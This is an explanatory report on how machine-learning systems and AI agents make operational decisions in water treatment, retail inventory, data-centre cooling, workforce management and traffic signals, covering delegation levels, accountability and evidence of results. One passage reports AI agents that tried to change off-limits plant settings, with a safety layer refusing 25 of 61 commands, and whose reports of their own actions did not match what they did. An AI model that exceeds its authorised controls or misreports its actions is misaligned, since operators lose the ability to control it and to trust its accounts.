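# Machine-Learning Systems in Charge of Large Companies and City Services: Decisions, Accountability, Failure and Capture

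## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to run a service?

Large companies, cities and utilities use machine-learning systems to set prices, order stock, schedule staff, time traffic signals and adjust industrial equipment. A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these systems only make suggestions to staff, while others change a price or open a valve with nobody watching. People say that both kinds "run" the service, which blurs a difference that is important when something goes wrong. An ordinary decision at a water works, how much of a chemical to add, shows this difference.

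### One dose, four delegation levels

River water carries particles too fine to settle by themselves, so treatment plants add a coagulant, often an aluminium compound, which makes the particles clump together and sink or catch in the filters. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, and too much wastes money and produces extra sludge. The right dose changes over time. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes a Korean plant that treats about 200,000 cubic metres a day. Its average dose in August 2020 was roughly three times February's, and the incoming water was more than eight times as cloudy.

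Without a machine-learning system, an operator finds the dose of coagulant with a jar test, stirring different amounts into beakers of raw water to see which clears best. She also relies on tables of old results and her own experience. A simple controller then adds the chemical in proportion to the flow. According to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by South Korea's public water corporation, people doing this work take over 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river.

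A utility's delegation level is how far it has handed a decision over to the system, and there are four levels. At the first, the system advises. A model predicts a dose from sensor readings, and the operator sets the pump herself or ignores the prediction. At the second, the system acts after approval. It prepares the command, and the pump changes when the operator confirms. At the third, the system acts unless stopped. It adjusts the pump every few minutes while the operator watches, and she can take back control with an override, an authorised act that pauses, reverses or replaces a system's decision. At the fourth, the system acts alone. Nobody routinely watches the dose, though fixed limits on the pump may still apply.

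The big step is from approval to override. If the operator is on the phone when a new dose is due, a system that needs approval leaves the dose as it was, while one that acts unless stopped changes it. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) also treat this as the crucial distinction, calling approval "human-in-the-loop" and override "human-on-the-loop". They add a mode called "human-in-command", in which people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and the system works only within them. That mode is compatible with any of the four levels. For example, a utility can set strict limits on the dose and still let the system act alone within them.

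Organisations move up the levels for mundane reasons. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators vetted and carried out each recommendation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this too much work and asked whether they could get the savings without it. Two years later the software was setting the cooling directly, every five minutes, and the operators could leave AI control at any time. The system had moved from advice to action-unless-stopped, largely to spare operators the work of following its recommendations.

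Public announcements rarely make the level clear. The city waterworks of Daejeon, in South Korea, put an automatic coagulant system into full operation in May 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*, the software both determines and controls the dose, which would fit either of the two upper levels. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a system demonstrated by a Korean research institute, in which seven models predict the dose each hour and a simulated copy of the plant tests the prediction before the real pump changes. This test does not make the system one that acts after approval, because software runs the test and approval requires a person's consent.

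### Four kinds of system

The delegation level describes who makes the final decision, but not what kind of software is used. The main distinction there is between software that follows rules people wrote and software whose behaviour came from data or training.

Fixed-rule automation follows rules that engineers chose and wrote down, such as "If the flow doubles, double the chemical." A rule may be bad or interact badly with other rules, but anyone who wants to know what the pump will do can read it.

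Statistical forecasting is different, even when the mathematics is old. The Korean dosing study fitted formulas to 8,303 hourly records from one year's operation, using six inputs such as turbidity (cloudiness), acidity and the previous day's dose. A plain linear formula missed the actual dose by 8.6% on average. The researchers then added powers and products of the inputs, up to 8,007 terms, and the formulas matched the data they were fitted to more and more closely. But on later records that the researchers had held back, the average error passed 100% once the formulas included powers of seven or higher. Nobody had written a rule that called for such doses, and someone reading the thousands of coefficients would have been unlikely to notice the problem. A standard correction, which pushes weak terms to zero, reduced the largest formula's error to about 7%.

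Even the good result shows only how closely the model matched the dose the plant had applied, which was not necessarily the best dose. In the linear version, the previous day's dose had most of the weight, so the formula had mostly learned the staff's habits. Huang, Chen and colleagues point out in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that most machine-learning models for this task learn from human judgments, and that operators often overdose to be sure of meeting the purity standard. A model trained on those judgments will therefore tend to overdose and waste chemical too, even though nobody decided that it should.

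Unlike a forecasting model, a learned controller chooses actions. Developers usually train one by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, mostly in a simulator, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. People decide how to score the results, and the program learns its tactics through training. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one such controller on the heating network of a research factory in Germany. The controller kept a heat store switched on permanently, flipped it back and forth between charging and discharging, and never used the second of two combined heat-and-power units. This steadied the temperature but didn't use the store to take advantage of swings in electricity prices. The older rule-based controller had never operated the plant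 that way.

In simulation, the learned controller cost less than the rules, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. On the real network it cost slightly more (8.6 against 8.3), and the shortfall below the target temperature was 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 under the rules. Three days on one testbed are not enough to show which method is cheaper in general, but they are a reason to be careful with results that come only from simulation, such as those in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), a study of a sluice gate on the Danish west coast. In that study, the learned controllers kept the water of a fjord within its safe range in every scenario, while the baseline controller let it leave that range more than a third of the time in the most common scenario, though by 2 cm at most.

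Behaviour that nobody programmed can also be an improvement. Google's cooling system began to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which saved energy and surprised the operators. But the same process can produce harmful behaviour too. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that training alone will not separate the two, because the standard methods maximise a total score and do not guarantee that a temperature or a concentration stays within bounds at every step. Engineers therefore add safety limits, which are fixed bounds on what a system may command, and have something other than the system enforce them. On the German network, the rule-based controller takes over whenever a buffer tank's temperature leaves its permitted range, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back within it.

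The newest kind is the AI agent, a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes agents that adjusted the air temperature and humidity of a real plant. In 12 of 14 runs they brought the reading into its target band without anyone touching the settings. They sent 61 commands to a safety layer, which refused 25. Most of the refused commands concerned settings that were off limits for that run. Eleven were for the chilled-water temperature, which, according to the plant's own reference knowledge, should be adjusted together with the supply air. So an agent may follow sound engineering advice and still exceed its authority. The agents' reports did not always match what they had done, so the reports are a poor basis for explaining a decision later.

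The kind of system and its level of autonomy vary independently. A fixed rule can act alone, as the flow-proportional pump does, and an AI agent can be limited to giving advice. Forecasts, learned controllers and agents may all behave in ways that nobody wrote down. This concern grows with the level of autonomy, because fewer people can intervene before the behaviour affects the pump.

### Where the software sits

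Operational technology is the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and traffic signals. Engineers commonly describe its layout with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels from the machinery up to the office. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in six other countries, describes typical uses of AI at each level. The table adds what each level corresponds to at a water works.

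| Purdue level | At the water works | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Turbidity meter, dosing pump | Readings that serve as training data |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computer that holds the pump at its set rate | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for one process | Models that warn of early signs of a fault |
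| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and scheduling for the whole works | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Purchasing, billing, planning | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of exported plant data |

Predictive models thus sit mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. Where a program runs does not determine what it can affect. Google's cooling software computed its settings in the cloud and sent them to local controllers, which checked them before acting. The agents in *Narrow and Deep* were language models whose commands changed settings on physical equipment. Safety depends on whether a program's output can become a command and what safeguards lie in between.

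### Many narrow decisions, and many parties

When machine learning "runs" a service, it usually makes many narrow, repeated decisions, with no single system in command of the whole. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* presents the corporation's works at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, as operating autonomously. Shin's more modest account of the technology divides treatment into eight processes, each with its own models, which recompute their outputs every one to five minutes. These models set the opening of the intake valves, the doses of coagulant, chlorine and ozone, the speed of the mixing paddles, the timetable for scraping out sludge and the rotation of the filters. Separate systems handle energy management, fault prediction and camera surveillance. None of the systems listed sets the price of water or decides whether to close the intake after a chemical spill.

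Such a plant also involves many people and organisations. At Hwaseong, K-water is both the owner of the plant and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Providers supply the system. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an international certification scheme for infrastructure, names the firm BizData as leader of a consortium of about 16 smaller companies. Two worked on autonomous operation, including the dosing, six on energy, five on fault prediction and three on video. The operator is the person on shift. A regulator sets or enforces the standard that the water must meet, and the people served drink the water and generally have no other supplier. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegation blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners, and having so many suppliers could make this worse.

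The terms oversight, accountability and legal liability, which people often use interchangeably, help to distinguish the parties' roles. Suppose that a storm muddies the river at night, the model sets too low a dose, and cloudy water reaches the mains. Oversight concerns whether the operator on shift could have noticed and switched the pump to manual control in time. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. In this case, the head of the utility has to tell the regulator the following week why the model was controlling the pump. Legal liability is at issue if a brewery sues over a spoiled batch and a court has to decide whether the utility or the provider pays.

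Any of them can exist without the others. An operator may have an override button but no legal responsibility, and a utility may pay damages without ever explaining how the dose came about. Laws do not always address them together either. As Sharma and Pursiainen describe it, the European Union's AI Act treats AI "safety components" in water, energy and road traffic as high-risk and requires, among other things, that they be designed so that competent people can oversee them. This requirement does not by itself determine whom the brewery can sue.

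All these arrangements assume that someone with legitimate authority controls the utility. A power vacuum is a period in which nobody with recognised authority effectively controls an institution or its systems. If a utility's board resigns during a bankruptcy and no one has the standing to replace it, the dosing models may keep setting the pump within limits that nobody is entitled to change. Capture means that people not authorised by a system's rules gain control of it, or that someone uses it for their ends. A contractor who keeps the administrator's password after the contract expires has captured the system, even if the water stays clean. Where a service consists of many narrow systems, a captor may need access to only one target or limit, such as the minimum pressure in one district.

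## Which decisions do large companies hand to these systems?

A shop that orders winter coats in August has much the same problem as the operator dosing river water. Its buyer has to commit before she knows what conditions will be, ordering too little or too much costs money, and she will face the same decision again soon. Large companies make millions of decisions like this, which is much of the reason they have handed them to software. The best evidence on how well this works comes from decisions about stock, because a retailer can try a new system on some of its products and leave the rest alone. There is less evidence on decisions about machinery, and the evidence on staff comes mostly from surveys.

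### How many to order

Suppose a shop buys an item for 6, sells it for 10 and clears any leftovers at the end of the season for 5. One more unit earns 4 if it sells at full price and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering if the chance of selling it at full price is above one in five. The shop should therefore keep adding units until the probability of meeting all demand reaches the target service level of 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after the street seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

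The rule needs a forecast of the spread of demand as well as its average. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, 80% of outcomes fall below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. The shop orders 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117, and can expect a profit of about 372.

If mean demand changes and nobody updates the forecast, the shop keeps ordering 117. This is an example of model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data.

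| True mean demand | Best order | Chance that 117 covers demand | Average number left over | Profit lost to the old forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 | 80% | 19 | 0 |
| 80 | 97 | 97% | 37 | 10 |
| 120 | 137 | 44% | 7 | 17 |

When mean demand falls to 80, expected profit drops by 90, but 80 of that would be lost even with an updated forecast, because there are fewer customers. Using the old forecast loses the other 10. Leftover stock roughly doubles, but the shop runs out far less often, so a manager who watches only for empty shelves will think the system has improved.

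A rise in demand costs more and is harder to see. The shop can never record more than 117 sales, so a model trained on its sales records will underestimate what customers wanted. Whether demand rises or falls, the damage also depends on the goods. A shop can clear twenty surplus coats at a small loss, but errors cost far more on things that are expensive and slow to resell, as Zillow found when its model mispriced the houses it bought.

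The mean and the spread are estimates, and later sales can show that they were wrong. The company partly chooses the other inputs, and these can change the order even when the forecast stays the same. If managers decide that each disappointed customer costs the shop another 5 in future business, a missed sale costs 9, the target rises to 0.9 and the order rises to about 126. If they instead sell leftover coats for 2, the shop loses 4 on each, the target falls to 0.5 and the order falls to 100. Someone therefore decides how much running out of stock matters before any software decides how many coats to buy.

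### Amazon's "hands off the wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to forecast demand for a brand's products, negotiate the price and place the orders. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, dates the effort to automate their work to 2012. Textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps a thousand products but failed for those that sold only occasionally, and Amazon had 20 million products to forecast. The machine-learning team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the outcome with the staff's results. Once the predictions were good enough, the company added them to the vendor managers' ordering tools as advice.

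In 2015 the project took the name "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers set high targets for the share of actions that staff should leave entirely to the software. *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, cites current and former employees who said that a manager who knew a brand was planning a big advertising campaign could at first simply raise the order. Later she had to justify doing so, and the push to automate made people reluctant to override the software. According to TheWrap, some changes needed approval from the executive in charge of the whole product category.

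A system like this officially acts unless stopped, but it comes close to acting alone because staff have to argue with their superiors to stop it. This makes a low override rate harder to interpret. Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, the company's own history, describes earlier trials in which algorithms managed some products, chosen at random, and staff managed others. Staff could overrule the algorithms and did so only a small percentage of the time. The low rate was decent evidence then that experienced buyers found little to correct. Once staff had to justify overrides, a low rate could just as well mean that they had given up on correcting the algorithms.

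Around 2014, by the same account, executives decided to fully automate whole categories. Someone at the meeting predicted chaos, but apparently none followed. Amazon reports that more products were in stock and that costs fell, but gives no figures for either claim.

When the system did make errors, they could be odd. It failed to forecast demand for white socks, for example, according to another excerpt from the book in TheWrap. A review found 58,000 colour categories in Amazon's data, many of them misspellings or variants, and the forecasts recovered once staff had standardised them. A sock buyer who still reviewed orders would probably have noticed a silly one at once. Many of the vendor managers have since moved to other jobs in the company.

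Explaining stock orders now takes a lot of staff time. Amazon Science quotes a vice president who says that hundreds of people answer questions from sellers and others about why stock levels have changed, and that this takes hundreds of hours.

### Learning to buy without the formula

In the ordering example, a model forecasts demand and a formula turns the forecast into an order. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon researchers dropped the formula and trained a neural network to produce the order directly.

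They did this by simulating different ordering policies on two years of real demand. The researchers assumed that Amazon's orders do not influence how many people want a product, how long suppliers take to deliver or what price competitors charge (which Amazon often matches). If that is right, they could calculate what any other policy would have earned. Where a product had sold out, they estimated the missing demand from the number of people who had looked at its web page. The simulation adds stock when a delivery arrives, subtracts it when somebody buys, and records the money spent and earned. Since each step is simple arithmetic, a program can calculate how a small change to the network would have changed total profit, adjust the network to increase profit, and repeat.

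The researchers trained the network on 104 weeks of data from a sample of 80,000 products and tested it on the last 19 weeks. On a scale where a buyer with perfect knowledge of the future scores 100, the learned policy scored 79 and the newsvendor rule 65. The newsvendor rule orders too much because it covers the whole wait for a delivery each time. When the researchers scaled down its orders to correct for this, it scored 74, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement was possible without reinforcement learning.

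The live trial is better evidence. It covered 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each product to the learned policy or to Amazon's production system at the time, which used the newsvendor rule. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, and the difference in revenue was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Few claims about machine learning in business are backed by a randomised comparison with the system in use. Still, the result comes from Amazon's own staff, the paper gives no margin of error for revenue, and a small loss of sales could have gone undetected.

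It is less clear how much of Amazon's buying now works this way. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the rival system at the Chinese company Alibaba, says that Amazon has adopted the method. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) continues the work at Amazon. It builds known features of good ordering policies into the network so that people can interpret it more easily and it copes better with unfamiliar data. An Amazon director told Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, that the company's supply-chain systems decide what to buy, where to put it and how to ship it to customers.

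People still choose which policy runs. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes how Amazon tests supply-chain policies in production and then launches them or rolls them back. A change in buying takes weeks to show up in revenue, because suppliers have to ship the goods and customers have to buy them. The results also often conflict. A policy may raise revenue but tie up more money, and the people responsible for each disagree about whether to keep it.

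Amazon has also begun to automate some of its bargaining with suppliers. Normally Amazon decides how many units it wants, and when and where it wants them, and the supplier decides how much of the order to fill. Amazon's *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* describes a nine-week pilot with a consumer-goods manufacturer in which software represented both sides. A coordinating program proposed a delivery plan and prices, each side's program returned the plan that side would prefer at those prices, and the coordinator adjusted its proposal until the two sides' plans matched. The supplier then paid Amazon for any extra cost of departing from Amazon's preferred plan. None of these systems runs a whole business, as AI agents have tried to do in small experimental shops.

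### One policy for a million decisions

Alibaba offers the fullest recent account of a learned system in charge of ordering. According to Xie and colleagues, as of October 2025 a single neural network handles reordering for everything Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its shopping platform, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with earlier research, in which learned policies matched good conventional rules only after heavy tuning and often performed worse than specialised rules.

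The researchers got past this by bringing back some of the old theory. Their network proposes a target stock level, and a simple formula then subtracts what is already in the warehouse or on its way. This discourages large orders when the shelves are full but doesn't rule them out, because the network could in principle learn to propose targets that cancel out the subtraction. To deal with drift, Alibaba aims to retrain the network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data.

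The policy choices in this system are easy to find. In one round of tests, the researchers trained the network to give a one-percentage-point cut in the share of days that end with a product sold out about the same weight as a two-day reduction in stock. In live use, the targets that the business enters into its operating system feed automatically into the score that the network learns to maximise, so anyone who can edit those targets can change a million orders without altering the model.

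Alibaba's reported gains shrank as the system spread. In a July 2024 pilot on 10% of its imported products, stock spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse than the change in the other 90% would have predicted. The company had picked products whose stock was in bad shape, so some would probably have recovered anyway. After a much wider rollout in April 2025, the reduction was one day for imports and two for domestic goods, with no clear change in how often products sold out. Too few products were left on the old system for a direct comparison, so Alibaba simulated what that system would have done. It estimated the saving in capital costs at 13.3 million yuan a year on stock worth 5 billion, or about 0.3%, which is a modest but worthwhile improvement on software that was already good.

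Many retailers publish much less than this. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Walmart had announced it was using AI tools to forecast demand and move stock to where it is needed in the United States, Costa Rica, Mexico and Canada. Walmart says projects that once took months now take weeks, but we can't tell from this who approves an order.

### Cooling and warehouse robots

Google's cooling software went through the same stages as Amazon's buying software, from advice in 2016 to direct control in 2018. A bad order costs money over several weeks, whereas a bad cooling command can overheat computers much sooner, so Google added more safeguards. As Gamble and Gao described the 2018 version, the system estimated a confidence level for each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the rest against limits that the operators had set, and the controllers on site checked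 them again. Google deliberately kept those limits narrow, even though this reduced the possible savings. By the company's own figures, energy savings still averaged around 30% after a few months.

Later projects elsewhere, including the German factory's heating network and the AI agents that adjusted a plant's air, have kept such safeguards. The savings have been less dependable, and the German controller achieved them only in simulation.

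In Amazon's warehouses, a model called DeepFleet directs the traffic of thousands of mobile robots. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, says the model cuts the robots' travel time by 10%. The same kinds of decision, such as where to send a worker and whether to record their speed, are more contentious when they affect warehouse and office workers.

### Instructing, monitoring and evaluating staff

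Algorithmic management is software that fully or partly does a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff. The main international evidence on it comes from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The survey asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries whether their firms had software for any of 15 uses. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results, and the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises them.

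| Kind of tool | Uses in the survey | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocating schedules; allocating activities; assigning clients; giving task instructions | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | Completed work; working time; speed; content or tone of calls and emails; location; fatigue or alertness; health and safety | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | Setting targets; rewarding good performance; sanctioning poor performance; keeping a leaderboard | 35% | 11% |

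In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries (from 76% in Italy to 81% in France) and 40% in Japan. American firms also used far more of the tools. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15, while most Japanese firms that had any had only one type.

Fewer firms used software for decisions with greater consequences for workers. Across all six countries, 23% used it to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance. Such sanctions are a step towards the automated dismissals that some laws restrict. The survey did not measure how much of each decision was left to the software. It counted a program that drafts next week's rota for a manager to correct the same as one that sends the rota straight to staff.

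Sixty per cent of the managers thought the software improved their decisions, mainly because it gave them more information, speed and freedom to decide. American managers commonly thought it reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used the tools also reported at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Managers said that they could not follow the software's reasoning (27%) or that it did not adequately protect workers' health (27%). Hostility to technology is unlikely to explain these answers, because the managers use the software to manage others and mostly approve of it. Nearly 90% of managers said that their firm had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, but the OECD did not test whether the safeguards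 worked.

### Why other surveys find less

Other figures for Europe are much lower than the OECD's 79%. Desmarais (2025), in the Euronews article *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports that a quarter of workplaces use algorithms or AI for decisions that affect their employees. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* cites EU research estimating that 42% of workers are subject to algorithmic management now and that 55.5% will be within five years. These figures can all be true because they measure different things.

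Part of the gap comes from definitions. The OECD's definition of algorithmic management includes software that only collects data about workers, and the OECD says this breadth explains its high figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines the term more narrowly, as the use of algorithms to coordinate people's work, and treats digital monitoring separately. Neither definition requires the software to use AI. An electronic clock that records when staff arrive would count under the OECD's definition but probably not under the Joint Research Centre's.

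Survey results also depend on who answers. The OECD asked managers, whereas *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez et al., 2025) surveyed employees. Managers know which software the firm has bought but may not know how many people it affects, while employees whose shifts have changed may not know that a program changed them.

Counting firms and counting workers can also give very different results, so a low percentage of firms using the software doesn't mean that few people are affected. If ten firms have 500 workers each, ninety have ten each, and only the ten large firms use the software, on all their workers, then 10% of firms have adopted it but about 85% of workers are subject to it.

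The choice of definition will have practical consequences if Europe legislates. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) made recommendations to the European Commission on 17 December 2025. The OECD points out that the EU's existing AI Act covers only tools that use AI. A scheduling program with fixed rules can give someone the same bad shifts as an AI tool and fall outside the Act.

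### What happens to the workload

Workers describe the effects less favourably than their managers do. In a survey of Norwegian workers summarised by FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, Hilde Nagell found that algorithmic management went together with heavier workloads, more stress, and less autonomy, job security and trust in the employer. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, cites similar findings from other worker surveys.

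An association in a survey cannot show that the software caused the extra work. A firm under pressure to cut costs might speed up the work and buy monitoring software at the same time, and its staff would report both. Surveys also record how busy people feel, which may not match their hours or output, and the Norwegian findings do not include a measured change in pay. A more convincing test would introduce the software in randomly chosen depots and compare their hours, injuries and earnings with those at the other depots, much as Amazon did when it tested its buying policy on 10,000 products.

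The surveys suggest that how a firm introduces the software matters. TUAC cites evidence from the Nordic countries that the harm is smaller where workers have real influence over the company's decisions. This seems plausible, since the people doing a job are well placed to say when a target is impossible. But in a Finnish survey that FEPS also summarises, fewer than half of the workers were satisfied with what their employer had told them or felt able to influence how it used algorithms. In the OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but TUAC notes that these were mainly managers.

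## Which decisions do cities and utilities hand to them?

Amazon could test a buying policy on 10,000 products because ordering coats has little effect on kettle sales. A city can't isolate its traffic lights in this way, because cars leaving one intersection soon reach the next. Most cities therefore compare traffic before and after a change, and the company or department responsible for the change usually takes the measurements. Water utilities mostly publish their own estimates of their savings. It is often easier to find out what a public system controls than how well it works.

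### How a traffic signal chooses

In traffic signal control, a phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light together, such as both directions of a main road. The simplest signals give each phase a fixed number of seconds. Actuated signals have detectors that extend a green while cars keep arriving. Adaptive systems recalculate timings from measurements across the network, and most early ones did so from a central computer. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area, and that traffic forecasts become less reliable as the network grows. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that each intersection can apply by itself.

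The best known of these is max pressure, which traffic engineers borrowed from research on radio networks. The pressure of a movement is the number of cars waiting to make it, minus the number already queuing in the street they would enter. The controller adds up the pressures in each phase and gives the green light to the phase with the highest total.

Suppose phase A serves two movements. Twelve cars are waiting to enter a street with a queue of 3, and 8 are waiting to enter a street with a queue of 2. In phase B, 9 cars are waiting to enter a street with a queue of 1, and 4 are waiting to enter an empty street.

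Pressure of A = (12 − 3) + (8 − 2) = 15

Pressure of B = (9 − 1) + (4 − 0) = 12

Phase A gets the green, and the controller repeats the calculation several seconds later. If the queue of 3 has grown to 9 by then and nothing else has changed, A's pressure drops to 9 and B gets the green. A still has 20 cars waiting and B has only 13, but sending more of A's cars into a nearly full street could block the intersection.

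The full rule has two weights that this example leaves out. It weights each queue ahead by the share of cars that will join it. If half the cars entering a street go on to a queue of 6 and the other half turn into an empty lane, the rule subtracts 3. It also multiplies each movement's pressure by the rate at which cars can leave on green. If A's movements can each release 1,400 cars an hour and B's can release 1,800, the totals become 21,000 for A and 21,600 for B, so B gets the green.

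Max pressure appeals to researchers because it has a mathematical guarantee. In a simplified model of traffic, if any way of timing the signals can stop the queues from growing forever, max pressure can too, and it needs no forecast of demand. The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths and shows that, whenever the network can cope with the traffic, max pressure tends to reduce this sum once the queues are long.

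The model assumes that a street can hold any number of cars, that cars reach the next queue instantly, that every turning movement has its own queue and that the share of drivers making each turn never changes. None of these assumptions holds on real streets. In a simulation by Al Asif and colleagues, the first car in a left-turn queue is waiting to enter a jammed lane and blocks everyone behind it. Because the rule uses average turning shares, it misses the jam, and the phase can keep its high pressure while no cars move. Field trials of the rule have been small. In one that Al Asif and colleagues cite, a version based on travel times shortened journeys by 4% compared with well-optimised fixed timings.

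Max pressure is a fixed rule whose arithmetic engineers can check by hand. Many learned controllers build on it by training to keep pressure low, but they may choose phases quite differently from the rule.

The apparent benefit of a learned traffic-signal controller depends on what it replaces. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a simulation of one intersection, the learned controller cut delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timings but by 34.4% compared with actuated signals, which respond to ordinary vehicle detectors. If the average delay under fixed timings were 100 seconds, it would be about 82 under actuated control and 54 under the learned controller, so actuated signals would achieve about two-fifths of the improvement. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists two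 obstacles to using such controllers on real roads: coping with traffic unlike anything in their training, and avoiding training from scratch for every new network.

### Who counts as traffic

The basic pressure rule counts only vehicles. Pedestrians can often cross while the traffic beside them has a green light, but thirty pedestrians waiting at the kerb will not make that light turn green any sooner.

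*A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (2024) compares two ways to include pedestrians. In the first, the controller checks every 20 seconds whether anyone has waited longer than a set limit and, if so, serves that crossing next. The second adds the pedestrian queue to the pressure. Suppose five people in the earlier example are waiting for phase B so they can cross. If the city counts each person as one car, B's pressure rises from 12 to 17 and exceeds A's 15. If it counts each person as half a car, B's pressure reaches only 14.5 and the people keep waiting. The city can't work out the right weight from traffic data, just as the retailer couldn't work out from sales data how much a disappointed customer matters.

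A city can also set limits that the software cannot change. In Boston, pedestrians get at least 20 seconds to use a 45-foot crossing, regardless of traffic, former Chief of Streets Jascha Franklin-Hodge explains in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. He argues that the balance between drivers and pedestrians is a question of values, which a smarter program would not solve.

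### What happened on the streets

The most famous traffic system is probably City Brain, which Alibaba built for its home city, Hangzhou. It uses traffic and weather data to adjust the lights. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that City Brain controlled 128 intersections over a year and that average speeds on those roads rose by 15.3%. The article does not mention who measured the speeds or what baseline they used.

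In January 2019 CNN reported that Alibaba's City Brain was coordinating more than 1,000 traffic signals in Hangzhou. The city had dropped from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities, and Alibaba credited the system. The drop is weak evidence that City Brain reduced congestion, because a city's ranking can improve when traffic gets worse elsewhere, and new metro lines or limits on driving could also have helped. Neither account includes an independent evaluation.

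The traffic-signal system in Tongzhou, a district of Beijing, changes its method with the time of day. When the roads are quiet, each intersection sets its own timing. As traffic builds up, the system coordinates the signals so that a driver who has stopped once can pass through three or four intersections without stopping again. At rush hour, it adjusts all the lights in the area together and diverts traffic at the area's edge.

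*Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, a case study by Zhang, An and colleagues for a United Nations initiative on smart cities, reports that average speeds rose by 15.6% and that travel times on main roads fell by 32.5%. Both figures are comparisons with the old fixed-time lights, which are fairly easy to improve on. They can't describe the same journeys, since a 15.6% rise in speed shortens a trip by only about 13.5%. Main roads may have gained much more than other roads. Diverting traffic also makes the results harder to judge, because drivers who take a longer route around the district may not appear in its averages. The study was not an independent check, because the data came from the internet and the traffic authorities' equipment, and two of the four people who led it work for Beijing municipal bodies.

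Police in Shanghai have a system that monitors 33,000 intersections and diagnoses common problems, though this doesn't mean the software controls the lights. The published improvement comes from just one intersection. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025), a longer east-west green and a shorter north-south one raised average speed there by 14.4%, even though traffic grew by 3.3%. The government chose this intersection as an example of success, so we can't infer much about the others from it.

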